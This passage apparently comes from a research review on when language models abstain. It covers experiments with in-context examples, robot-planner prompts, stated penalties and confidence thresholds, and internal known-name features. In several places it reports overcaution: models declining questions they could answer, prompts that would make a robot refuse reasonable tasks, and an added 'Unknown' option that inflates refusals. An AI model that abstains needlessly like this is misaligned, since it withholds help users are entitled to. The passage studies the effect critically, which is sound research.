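Among the 17 open models in this part of the test, examples without abstentions lowered the abstention rate in 13 and raised it in 3, with a median change of about −2 points. Examples that included some abstentions raised the rate in 11 models and lowered it in 6, with a median change of less than +1 point. These counts exclude four GPT models, for which the paper reports an abstention rate of exactly zero in every condition. That uniformity is suspicious and may have more to do with how the researchers extracted the answers than with the models.

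This pattern suggests that models tend to copy the kind of response they see in the examples. The questions changed along with the examples, so the comparison can't isolate the influence of the examples. Still, the negligible average effect is only weak evidence against using examples that consistently demonstrate abstention.

### Did the added option have the largest effect?

Machcha and colleagues conclude that adding an option to abstain has a much larger effect than removing information from the question. This is partly true by construction for the abstention rate, because a model cannot abstain in their format without that option.

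They also report that the option made models more uncertain. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses test cases with known answers to build, for each question, a set of options with a 90% chance of including the right one. A larger set indicates more uncertainty, but adding an option also raises the largest possible size of the set. In some of the MedQA results for GPT models, the set grew from exactly 5 options to exactly 6. It included every option both times, so the increase doesn't show that those models became less sure.

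The option to abstain could also lower accuracy considerably. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 54% of the intact MedQA questions correctly without it. With the option, the model abstained on 38% of the questions and answered another 38% correctly. Random abstention at that rate would have left about 34% correct, so the model was only slightly better than chance at picking the questions it would get wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, about two in five of its abstentions replaced a correct answer.

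The option also did not ensure that models abstained when a necessary fact was missing. Human annotators examined 49 incomplete questions and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models they checked abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11.

### Large gains in robot planning

The strongest results in favour of prompting come from *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, a May 2026 preprint on robots. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, as planners that turn a spoken or written request into actions. Each test item pairs a photograph with an instruction that the robot should not carry out as given.

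The robot instructions cover eight reasons for abstaining. The object may be absent, or several objects may fit the description. The instruction may leave out the target or depend on the user's taste. It may also be physically impossible ("Put the keyboard inside the cup"), require a sense the robot lacks, contradict itself, or assume something false about the scene. Across the full set of 6,069 instructions, the best of six leading models abstained on 39%. The models did especially badly when several objects fit the description, and usually picked one instead of abstaining.

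Yeke and colleagues compared four prompts on a sample of 1,000 instructions, using two models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview is a Google model designed for robots, and GPT-5.4 Mini is a smaller general model from OpenAI.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Permission with a list of cases | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Short permission with nine examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
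| List of cases and nine examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The nine examples consisted of one abstention for each of the eight reasons and one ordinary task that the robot should carry out. The same prompt also told the model that it could abstain and that abstaining was "a valid and expected robot behavior". With this prompt, abstention rose from 18.2% to 90.5% for Gemini and from 15.4% to 76.0% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Yeke and colleagues did not test the examples and the short permission separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

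The instruction-only prompt, which gave permission to abstain and listed the eight kinds of case, worked about as well for Gemini as the short permission with examples, and 12 points better for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding the examples to the list gained another 2.8 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

With another prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini classified the responses as action or abstention. Its labels had matched human labels on 97.5% of 200 responses in an earlier check, so classification errors are unlikely to explain gains of 60 points or more. The larger problem is that every instruction in the test called for abstention, so Yeke and colleagues didn't measure how often the new prompts would make a robot refuse a reasonable request. The one executable example may have limited such refusals.

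The test also favoured the prompts, because both the list and the examples covered exactly the eight reasons the researchers had used to generate the instructions. A robot in use would face other problems, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would extend to them.

Prompting also helped on AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues consider their longer system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) useful in practice, but they don't think it fixes models' inability to reason about uncertainty. Their result supports the narrower finding from robot planning that models overlook or ignore many flaws in a request unless the prompt asks them to address those flaws.

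### Why the results differ

The three experiments with in-context examples differed in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Abstain-QA | MedAbstain | Yes-Man study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per prompt | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Abstentions among them | Not mentioned | None, or about one in four | 8 |
| Encouragement to abstain | In some runs | None | In every prompt with examples |
| Reason to abstain | Correct option missing | Important medical fact missing | Problem with the instruction or its fit to the scene |
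| Cost of needless abstention | Measured | Visible in accuracy on intact questions | Not measured |
| Change in abstention with examples | Up for GPT-4 Turbo, level or down for Mistral 7B | Small on average, with large changes both ways | Large rise, but the prompt also gave permission |

The medical and robot results most plausibly differ because of what the examples contained. Eight of the nine examples in the robot prompt were abstentions, each with a reason. In the medical prompts, only one of the four examples was an abstention, and the researchers had assigned the abstentions at random. Consistent with this explanation, most models abstained less when they saw only answered questions.

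The tasks also differed in how easily a model could detect the reason to abstain. A planner can compare the words "red mug" with a picture that contains no red mug, and it can use a list of possible problems to decide which comparisons to make. A medical question with an important fact removed may still read like a complete exam question, and noticing the gap takes medical knowledge. Questions whose answers the model doesn't know are harder still, because a list of flaws in questions can't help it notice a gap in its own knowledge. The intact medical questions come closest to testing whether a model can notice such gaps, and Qwen 2.5 7B's abstentions on them were only slightly better than random.

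The baseline prompts also differed. Yeke and colleagues' default prompt asked the model what it would do to complete the task and did not mention abstaining. Some of the gain may therefore have come from telling the model that refusing was acceptable, rather than from helping it notice problems. The models in Abstain-QA already had an option to abstain, so telling them they could use it had less room to change their behavior.

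The robot results might have looked worse on a test that also included tasks the robot should carry out. The warning that made Mistral 7B decline most of the altered MMLU questions also made it decline most of the intact ones. A robot given a prompt with the same effect would score well on Yeke and colleagues' test but be nearly useless.

The effect of examples depends less on model size than Madhusudhan and colleagues' results for two models might suggest. On MedQA questions with a missing fact, examples raised Qwen 2.5 14B's abstention rate from 21% to 30% but lowered that of Qwen 3 14B, a newer model of the same size, from 28% to 10%. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to keep the questions and instructions the same and change only the share of abstentions among the examples. None of the three experiments did this.

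## Do models follow a stated penalty or confidence threshold?

A prompt can state the points for each outcome, or the confidence above which answering is expected to score better than abstaining, rather than only warn that errors are serious. Models respond mostly to the mention of abstaining in such prompts and much less to the number. Some large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still too rarely at high thresholds. In other tests, raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 had almost no effect.

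### Writing the scoring rule into the prompt

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if its prompt states how errors and abstentions will be scored. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. If the scoring rule is hidden, a model that happens to have the level of caution the rule rewards can outscore one with better judgment. Stating the rule lets a model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

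In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues worded the rule as a penalty for wrong answers. In their 2026 experiments, they instead gave partial credit for abstaining, which they consider easier to understand. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the better choice between answering and abstaining is the same as under a 3-point penalty for wrong answers.

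A confidence threshold of zero tells the model never to abstain, and at least one model almost always complied. In a new run on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly when the prompt stated no rule. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it abstained on 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. If its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so without the rule it had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong.

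The main case study tested four leading models at stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The table gives their scores in points per hundred questions when a wrong answer loses 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The last column adds the consistency check between two answers.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
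| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule raised every score, and all four models abstained more at higher thresholds. But they still answered too often at 0.75 and 0.9, where all four had negative scores. The consistency check improved the scores at every penalty, so the models could have made better decisions about when to answer without knowing more.

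### What following a threshold requires

More abstention at a higher threshold may not show that a model is following the threshold, because a prompt that states one also mentions abstaining, and the mention alone could have an effect. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a model can follow the rule and benefit from it only if abstaining is an available reply, the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it compares that estimate with the threshold.

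An experimenter can't directly observe a model's estimate of its chance of being right, but can check whether its decisions are consistent with the stated threshold. A model that follows the threshold should decline a question at 0.5 only if it puts its chance of being right at 50% or less, and answer the same question at 0.9 only if it puts that chance above 90%. It can't do both unless its estimate changed with the threshold. Raising the threshold should therefore never turn an abstention into an answer, and coverage should fall or stay level. A model that declines every question also passes these checks, so passing them doesn't prove compliance.

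### The threshold's effect in small open models

Moon's study, a single-author preprint from November 2026, tests these points on 12 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They come from four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Moon tested each model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at release. The questions ask for short facts and come from two public collections, TriviaQA and PopQA.

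The basic prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording to tell the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, and to state the credit for abstaining. A second version added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". Moon ran both versions on the same 500 questions at several thresholds. Another language model classified each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Its classifications matched carefully checked labels for 97% of a random sample of 240 replies to the basic prompt.

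The table shows the share of questions on which the models abstained. The last three rows show Moon's additional tests of larger or different models.

| Model | Rule only, 0.5 | Rule only, 0.9 | With "I abstain" line, 0.5 | With "I abstain" line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
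| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered mean abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more. Even with no scoring rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

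Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, abstention was 24% when the rule was expressed as point penalties, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. A plain request to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, with no number, gave 55%. The "I abstain" line both names a reply and restricts the format, so Moon can't fully separate the two effects. But a request to keep the reply to a few words lowered abstention to 9%, which suggests that short replies alone don't explain the increase.

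Moon also looked for questions that a model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one. Under the basic prompt, these made up 1% to 40% of the questions, depending on the checkpoint, with a mean of 13.5%. The share depends on what counts as abstaining, because many replies conveyed uncertainty without declaring it at the start. When only abstentions declared in the first sentence are counted, it is 32% to 54% for the OLMo 3 checkpoints and at most 2.3% for the others. The inconsistency is therefore well established for OLMo 3 but doubtful for the rest. The experiment also can't rule out that stating a different threshold changed the model's estimate.

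### Was there room for abstention to rise?

With the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints already declined 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5. Abstention could rise by only 7 more points, so its failure to rise might be a ceiling effect rather than evidence that the checkpoints did not respond to the threshold.

Moon answers that abstention also failed to rise without the line, where it started at 24%. Abstention rose by at most 3.4 points in four other open models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions even with the line. These are good replies, because abstention would have risen far more under a calibrated policy. When Moon converted the checkpoints' P(True) scores into calibrated probabilities, on average 46% of their answers scored above 0.5 and only 4% above 0.9. Even with the line, there was some room for more caution, since only 81% of the few remaining answers were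 right at a threshold of 0.9.

The ceiling leaves open the possibility that the checkpoints were applying the rule, but to estimates that put almost every answer below 50%. This would fit the results with the line, where few decisions were inconsistent across thresholds. OLMo 3 7B would have needed such low estimates for 483 of the 500 questions, and it got 32% of those right when the prompt told it to answer. A model with estimates like these could follow the rule perfectly and still be nearly useless. Testing whether models fail to compare their estimates with the threshold requires an experiment that doesn't depend on those estimates.

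### Supplying the probability

Moon attempted this with a second test. For 50 questions, the prompt included the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability from 20% to 95% that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. The stated probabilities were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9. At either threshold, it should abstain at 20% and answer at 95%. Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, then subtracted the fall in cases where the right decision stayed the same from the fall in cases where it changed. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged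 0.037.

That score is very low even for a model that responds gradually, since a smooth curve centered on the correct thresholds could score 0.22. But the test isolated the comparison better in some models than in others. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability, while Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer. The evidence that models fail to apply the threshold is therefore strongest for OLMo 3.

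Removing the question and answer from the prompt, leaving only the numbers, raised the average score to 0.18 and the Tülu 3 checkpoints' scores to between 0.30 and 0.51. Some of these models can evidently compare two numbers to a degree, but do so much less when the prompt includes an answer. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the answer present, although Moon tested them on only 20 questions. In the main experiment, where these two models had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

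### Penalties of up to 100 points

Two groups tested much larger models with penalties that should have made them decline almost any question they were unsure about. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for an error from 0 to 100 points. Their test, RiskEval, uses grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The models could answer or abstain, and in some runs they also stated how confident they were.

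The models' abstention rate barely changed as the penalty grew. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is appropriate because the penalty for an error doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether each decision to answer or abstain matched the model's stated confidence. At a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% on Humanity's Last Exam, but its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time at penalties of 10 or more. When Wang and colleagues used its stated confidence to decide for it, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled to make penalties comparable, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models in this comparison improved.

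Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The results are stronger evidence of the failure to act than of the useful information. All ten models still had negative scores after the correction, so each would have done better by declining every question. Their stated confidence was far too high on these questions. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, stated an average confidence of 91%, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 84 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may also differ from whatever internal signal influences its decision.

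Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They gave 11 frontier models questions from grade-school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with either no penalty or a stated penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The prompts allowed abstention and asked the models to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions while getting more than 10% wrong. On the mathematics questions, abstention stayed near zero even at a penalty of 100.

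A model that answers every question scores much worse as the penalty for wrong answers rises. If it gets 10% wrong, it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1, but 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 at a penalty of 100. A model that always abstains scores 0. Models that reason before answering, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, had no special advantage.

Prompts can greatly change how often a model abstains. One prompt took GPT-5-mini from 63% abstention to almost none, and one added line took Moon's checkpoints from 20% to 91%. The stated penalties did not make abstention vary with the stakes, but Mohamadi and colleagues read this too broadly, as a sign that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over no answer.

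### Studies that found a response to the stakes

Moon summarizes three studies by other researchers in which abstention did change with the stated stakes, as it did in Kalai and colleagues' case study. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) stated rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Frontier models declined more often as the penalty grew, but they still didn't always make the choices that would have maximized their scores. They chose better when the decision was posed as a separate problem, or when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This fits Moon's finding that models handled the threshold better when there was no question to answer.

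Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models a confidence threshold in *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*. Large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but again not as the rule prescribes. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions, which would be right only if nearly half its answers had less than a 10% chance of being correct. It was probably too cautious there, whereas Kalai and colleagues' models were not cautious enough at thresholds of 75% and 90%. Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, helped to cause it, so a model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer and still apply the wrong cut-off.

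*I-CALM*, by Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the models' decisions were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for an error. This could help explain why penalties of up to 100 points had so little effect, since abstaining earned nothing in those tests. But Moon's prompts did offer a reward, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed how often the models abstained. Moon suggests that the two results are consistent if models respond mainly to whether abstaining earns anything and much less to how much.

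### How the findings fit together

Most of these results make sense if a scoring rule has two separate effects. Mentioning or rewarding abstention can make a model much more willing to abstain. The specific penalty or threshold has a smaller effect, which appeared in several large models and was nearly absent from Moon's small ones. Even where it appeared, the models' decisions still didn't match the rule.

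This doesn't explain why the frontier models tested by Mohamadi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues responded so little, while those in the other studies abstained more as the stakes rose. The type of question may be one reason. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, for which "I don't know" is a natural reply, whereas the natural response to a mathematics problem is to work toward a solution. But question type can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues found that models responded to the stakes on multiple-choice questions. The studies also used different models and different wording, and Moon's paraphrases show that wording alone can change abstention by 25 points at the same threshold. Testing the same models on every combination of question type and wording could separate these causes.

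Model size may matter too. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. All of Moon's models had 32 billion weights or fewer, so the results provide little evidence of whether the trend continues in larger models.

The latest frontier results among these studies come from February 2026, when Kalai and colleagues queried their four models, so they can't establish how the frontier models of late 2026 behave. Newer models may estimate their chance of being right more accurately but still not compare that estimate with a stated threshold. A test would need to put the same questions to each model at several thresholds, with and without an explicit way to abstain, and track whether the model answers or abstains on each question. It should include low thresholds, because a test with only high ones can't detect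 the excessive caution that GPT-4o appeared to show at 10%.

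## Why are the gains from prompting often small?

A prompt can change a model's abstention rate by tens of percentage points and still barely improve its choice of which questions to decline. It is the gains in this choice that are often small, and they would show up as lower risk at matched coverage or a higher AUROC. There are four plausible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same model:

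- A prompt changes how confident the model has to be before it answers, but adds no information about what it knows.
- In-context examples convey the format and frequency of abstentions, but not which questions this model gets wrong.
- Later training has left the model with a habit of abstaining when certain cues appear.
- The decision depends on signals inside the model that a prompt only partly affects.

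### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a model has a confidence score for each possible answer and abstains if the score is below a cut-off. The scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap a great deal.

With the cut-off at 0, the model abstains on 50% of the questions it would get wrong and 16% of those it would get right. If a stricter prompt raises the cut-off to 1, these figures rise to 84% and 50%. The AUROC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76 at any cut-off, because it depends only on the difference between a random right answer's score and a random wrong one's, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2.

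The table shows the results for 100 questions, half of which the model would get right if it answered them all.

| | Cut-off at 0 | Cut-off at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 42 | 25 |
| Wrong answers given | 25 | 8 |
| Abstentions | 33 | 67 |
| Risk | 37% | 24% |
| Score with a 1-point penalty for errors | 17 | 17 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty for errors | −33 | 1 |

Risk falls by 13 points even though the model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Better separation would move the mean scores for right and wrong answers further apart. If the mean for right answers were 2, the AUROC would be 0.92, and risk at the same 33% coverage would be about 7% instead of 24%.

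Moving the cut-off can still be worthwhile. It doesn't change the score when the penalty for an error is 1 point, but raises it by 34 points when the penalty is 3.

### Does a prompt do more than move the cut-off?

An instruction such as "answer only if you know" is the same for every model, so it can't contain information about which facts a particular model has learned. At most, it can make the model use information it already has.

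Some earlier results fit this explanation. When Pan and colleagues changed the prompt, the Refusal Index varied much less than the abstention rate. Running the example's calculation backward from Mistral 7B's abstention rates on altered and intact exam questions gives an estimate of the distance between the two groups' means. Without a warning in the prompt, the estimate is 0.46 standard deviations. With the warning, the model abstained far more on both groups, but the estimate is only 0.38.

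A study of images and text allows a more direct comparison. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a small open model, on UNK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures with four options each, including "Unanswerable". Some questions didn't fit the picture. In one condition, the prompt told the model not to guess and to reply "unanswerable" if, for instance, an important object was missing. In another, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and added a fixed amount to the model's internal score for "Unanswerable" before it chose the highest-scoring option, which only moves the cut-off.

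| Condition | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| 2 added to the abstention score | 29.4% | 53.8% |
| 5 added | 9.2% | 88.4% |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| 7 added | 0.8% | 99.2% |

The prompt's result lies almost on a straight line between the results for 5 and 7. On that line, a model that declined 93.8% of the unanswerable questions would answer about 5% of the answerable ones correctly, compared with 6.1% for the prompt. So the prompt achieved little more than a constant push toward abstaining. However, the test was very hard for this model, which even with no change answered only 37.5% of the answerable questions correctly, when random guessing among four options would get 25%.

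The same comparison is less one-sided on MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable picture question with an unsolvable version. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the solvable version correctly and declines to answer the other. When the unsolvable version left out the correct option, the model earned credit for 37.7% of pairs with the prompt and 37.6% with the best constant push. When none of the options suited the question, it earned credit for 50.5% with the prompt and 43.5% with the best constant push. In a third group, where the question didn't suit the picture, the results for the constant push look unreliable. Adding 0.5 to the abstention score apparently reduced the share of unsolvable questions the model declined from 78.1% to 56.3%, but raising that score could not by itself make the model decline fewer questions.

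A prompt can help a model choose which questions to abstain on when a question's flaw is visible in its text. Questions whose answers the model doesn't know have no such flaw, so for them it is more plausible that prompts mostly move the cut-off for abstaining.

### What in-context examples can convey

Examples show a model how to phrase an abstention and roughly how often to abstain. They give it much less information about which questions it will get wrong, because those differ from model to model. Suppose the examples include an answer to a question about a capital city and an abstention on a question about a minor film director. A model could infer that it should decline questions about obscure people. But it may have learned plenty about that director and almost nothing about another person whose name looks no more obscure.

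Copying the frequency of abstentions in the examples can also do harm. If four of ten examples are abstentions, a model might decline 40 questions out of 100 to match. A model that would have got 80 right is then too cautious, because at least 20 of its abstentions replace correct answers, even if it declines every question it would have got wrong. A model that would have got only 30 right is not cautious enough, because at least 30 of the 60 answers it gives are wrong.

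A developer could test the model first, then write examples in which it declines only the questions it got wrong. These examples might reveal a broad pattern, such as frequent errors on dates. They would help less with isolated facts, because a model's failure to learn one person's birthday reveals little about whether it has learned another's.

The medical results fit this explanation, since most models abstained less when all the examples were answers and more when some were abstentions. Mistral 7B's results are harder to reconcile with it. Adding five solved exam questions to the warning raised the distance between altered and intact questions from 0.38 to 0.88 standard deviations. The examples weren't a record of Mistral's own errors, so they can't have given it information about the gaps in its knowledge. The warning had made it decline almost indiscriminately, and the examples may have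 shown it how to handle this kind of question. If so, learning the format can sometimes also improve a model's choice of which questions to decline.

This explanation remains an inference, because none of the experiments changed only the share of abstentions among the examples.

### Abstention as a learned habit

If later training teaches a model to abstain when it sees certain cues, a prompt containing those cues could make the model decline questions it can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect Abstention Inflation.

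Three models answered logic problems in which a set of statements made a conclusion either true or false. Half the problems came from FLD, a collection of artificial problems with up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, whose problems people wrote in ordinary language. The models answered each problem twice, once with only "True" and "False" as options and once with "Unknown" (or "Uncertain" for FOLIO) as a third option, which was never correct in this part of the experiment.

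| Model and problems | Correct with two options | Correct with three options | Abstained with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

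The third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average. A similar option lowered accuracy on ordinary four-option questions by only 1.2 points. The models came from a partner company's own installation, and Ling and colleagues report that they performed very differently from the public versions, so these figures may not apply to those.

The effect persisted when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", with the abstention rate changing by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself, rather than its meaning, triggers the effect. But the instruction still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". Since "True" and "False" were already listed, a model could infer that the odd word stood for "undetermined". The experiment shows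 that the word "Unknown" isn't necessary, but not that a meaningless third option would have the same effect.

#### Could the models have answered?

The researchers then told the models to choose "True" or "False" for the problems they had declined. They got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. If a model can solve a share α of these problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is α + (1 − α)/2, which makes α about 32%. On this estimate, the model could have found the answer in roughly a third of the cases where it abstained. The figure may be too high, because the researchers also urged the models in the new prompt to pay more attention and told them that the problem could be solved.

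The two-option task may also be easier for a reason unrelated to abstention. A model that can't find a proof can choose "False" and will often be right. With a third option, the same failure points to "Unknown". In one of the paper's examples, the premises include that Jack is either a human or a phone, and the conclusion is that he is an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano answered "False" with two options and "Uncertain" with three. In the three-option version, it reasoned only that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone. It missed the proof that he is human and therefore not a phone, so its reasoning supported "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case in which the model refuted the conclusion and then abstained.

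The models chose the third option for 85.1% of a separate set of undetermined problems, compared with 34.5% of the solvable ones, so they were not choosing it blindly either. They also abstained more on problems with more steps, as expected if they were uncertain. They abstained again in all three repeat runs on 66.1% of the problems they had declined. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable bias, but consistent difficulty with the same problems would also produce this result.

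#### Where the habit might come from

Ling and colleagues argue that the model's middle layers contain the right answer and that later layers override it. Layers are the successive stages of computation that turn a prompt into a response. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In OLMo 3 7B, offering "Unknown" raised that word's score sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers.

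The researchers inferred that the right answer was in the middle layers, but they didn't check those layers for "True" or "False". The models' written reasoning isn't clear evidence of this either. A separate classifier found that the reasoning supported the correct label in 40.6% of the declined problems and the opposite label in 37.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

There is better evidence that training matters. The third option raised the log-odds of "Unknown" at the final layer by 5.4 in the pretrained OLMo model and by 11.7 after supervised fine-tuning. In a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the rise was only 0.6. Any model that follows the new instruction should show some rise, but the difference between versions suggests that fine-tuning strengthened the response. In Google's Gemma 4 family, fine-tuned chat models abstained more than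 their pretrained versions at the two smallest sizes, but the gap mostly disappeared at the two largest. Such a habit may therefore explain some needless abstention in small models, but less in larger ones.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Models also contain information about what they know, and this information affects whether they abstain. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, and researchers can strengthen or weaken its direction in the hidden state.

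The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers, they found some features that were active almost only for known names and others that were active almost only for unknown names. One of the unknown-name features was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan". The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four subjects.

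Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features to test whether they affected abstention. This technique, called steering, adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state x:

x_new = x + αd.

On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the Gemma 2 2B chat model decline almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one case made it invent facts about a nonexistent player. The model declined far less often after the researchers altered its weights so that it could no longer write to the unknown-name direction.

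These results are causal because the researchers changed the features and compared the effects with those of changing random features. But the added vectors were about twice as large as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name feature also reduced the model's attention to the name, which interferes with recalling facts about it. Steering may therefore have changed what the model could recall as well as its willingness to answer.

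The sparse autoencoders learned their features from the pretrained model, yet these features controlled abstention in the chat model, so fine-tuning seems to have connected abstention to a signal that already existed. But a prompt can't necessarily make good use of that signal. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, Gemma 2 2B favored "Yes" even for unknown names, although its hidden states distinguished them from known ones. Strengthening the known-name or unknown-name feature moved the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

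### Why a familiar name can lead to a wrong answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, traced how those features influenced each other, and tested the connections by changing features in the original model.

Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for known names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognize, those features stayed active and the model apologized instead of answering. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer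 features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made Claude decline to answer. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Claude declined to name a paper. An instruction to answer only when sure could fail in the same way if the model's confidence comes largely from recognizing the name.

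The study doesn't establish how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are a biased sample. They also needed strong interventions to change the output. Contrary to one prediction, activating the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. The known-name mechanism is therefore real, but it is probably only part of what determines whether the model abstains.

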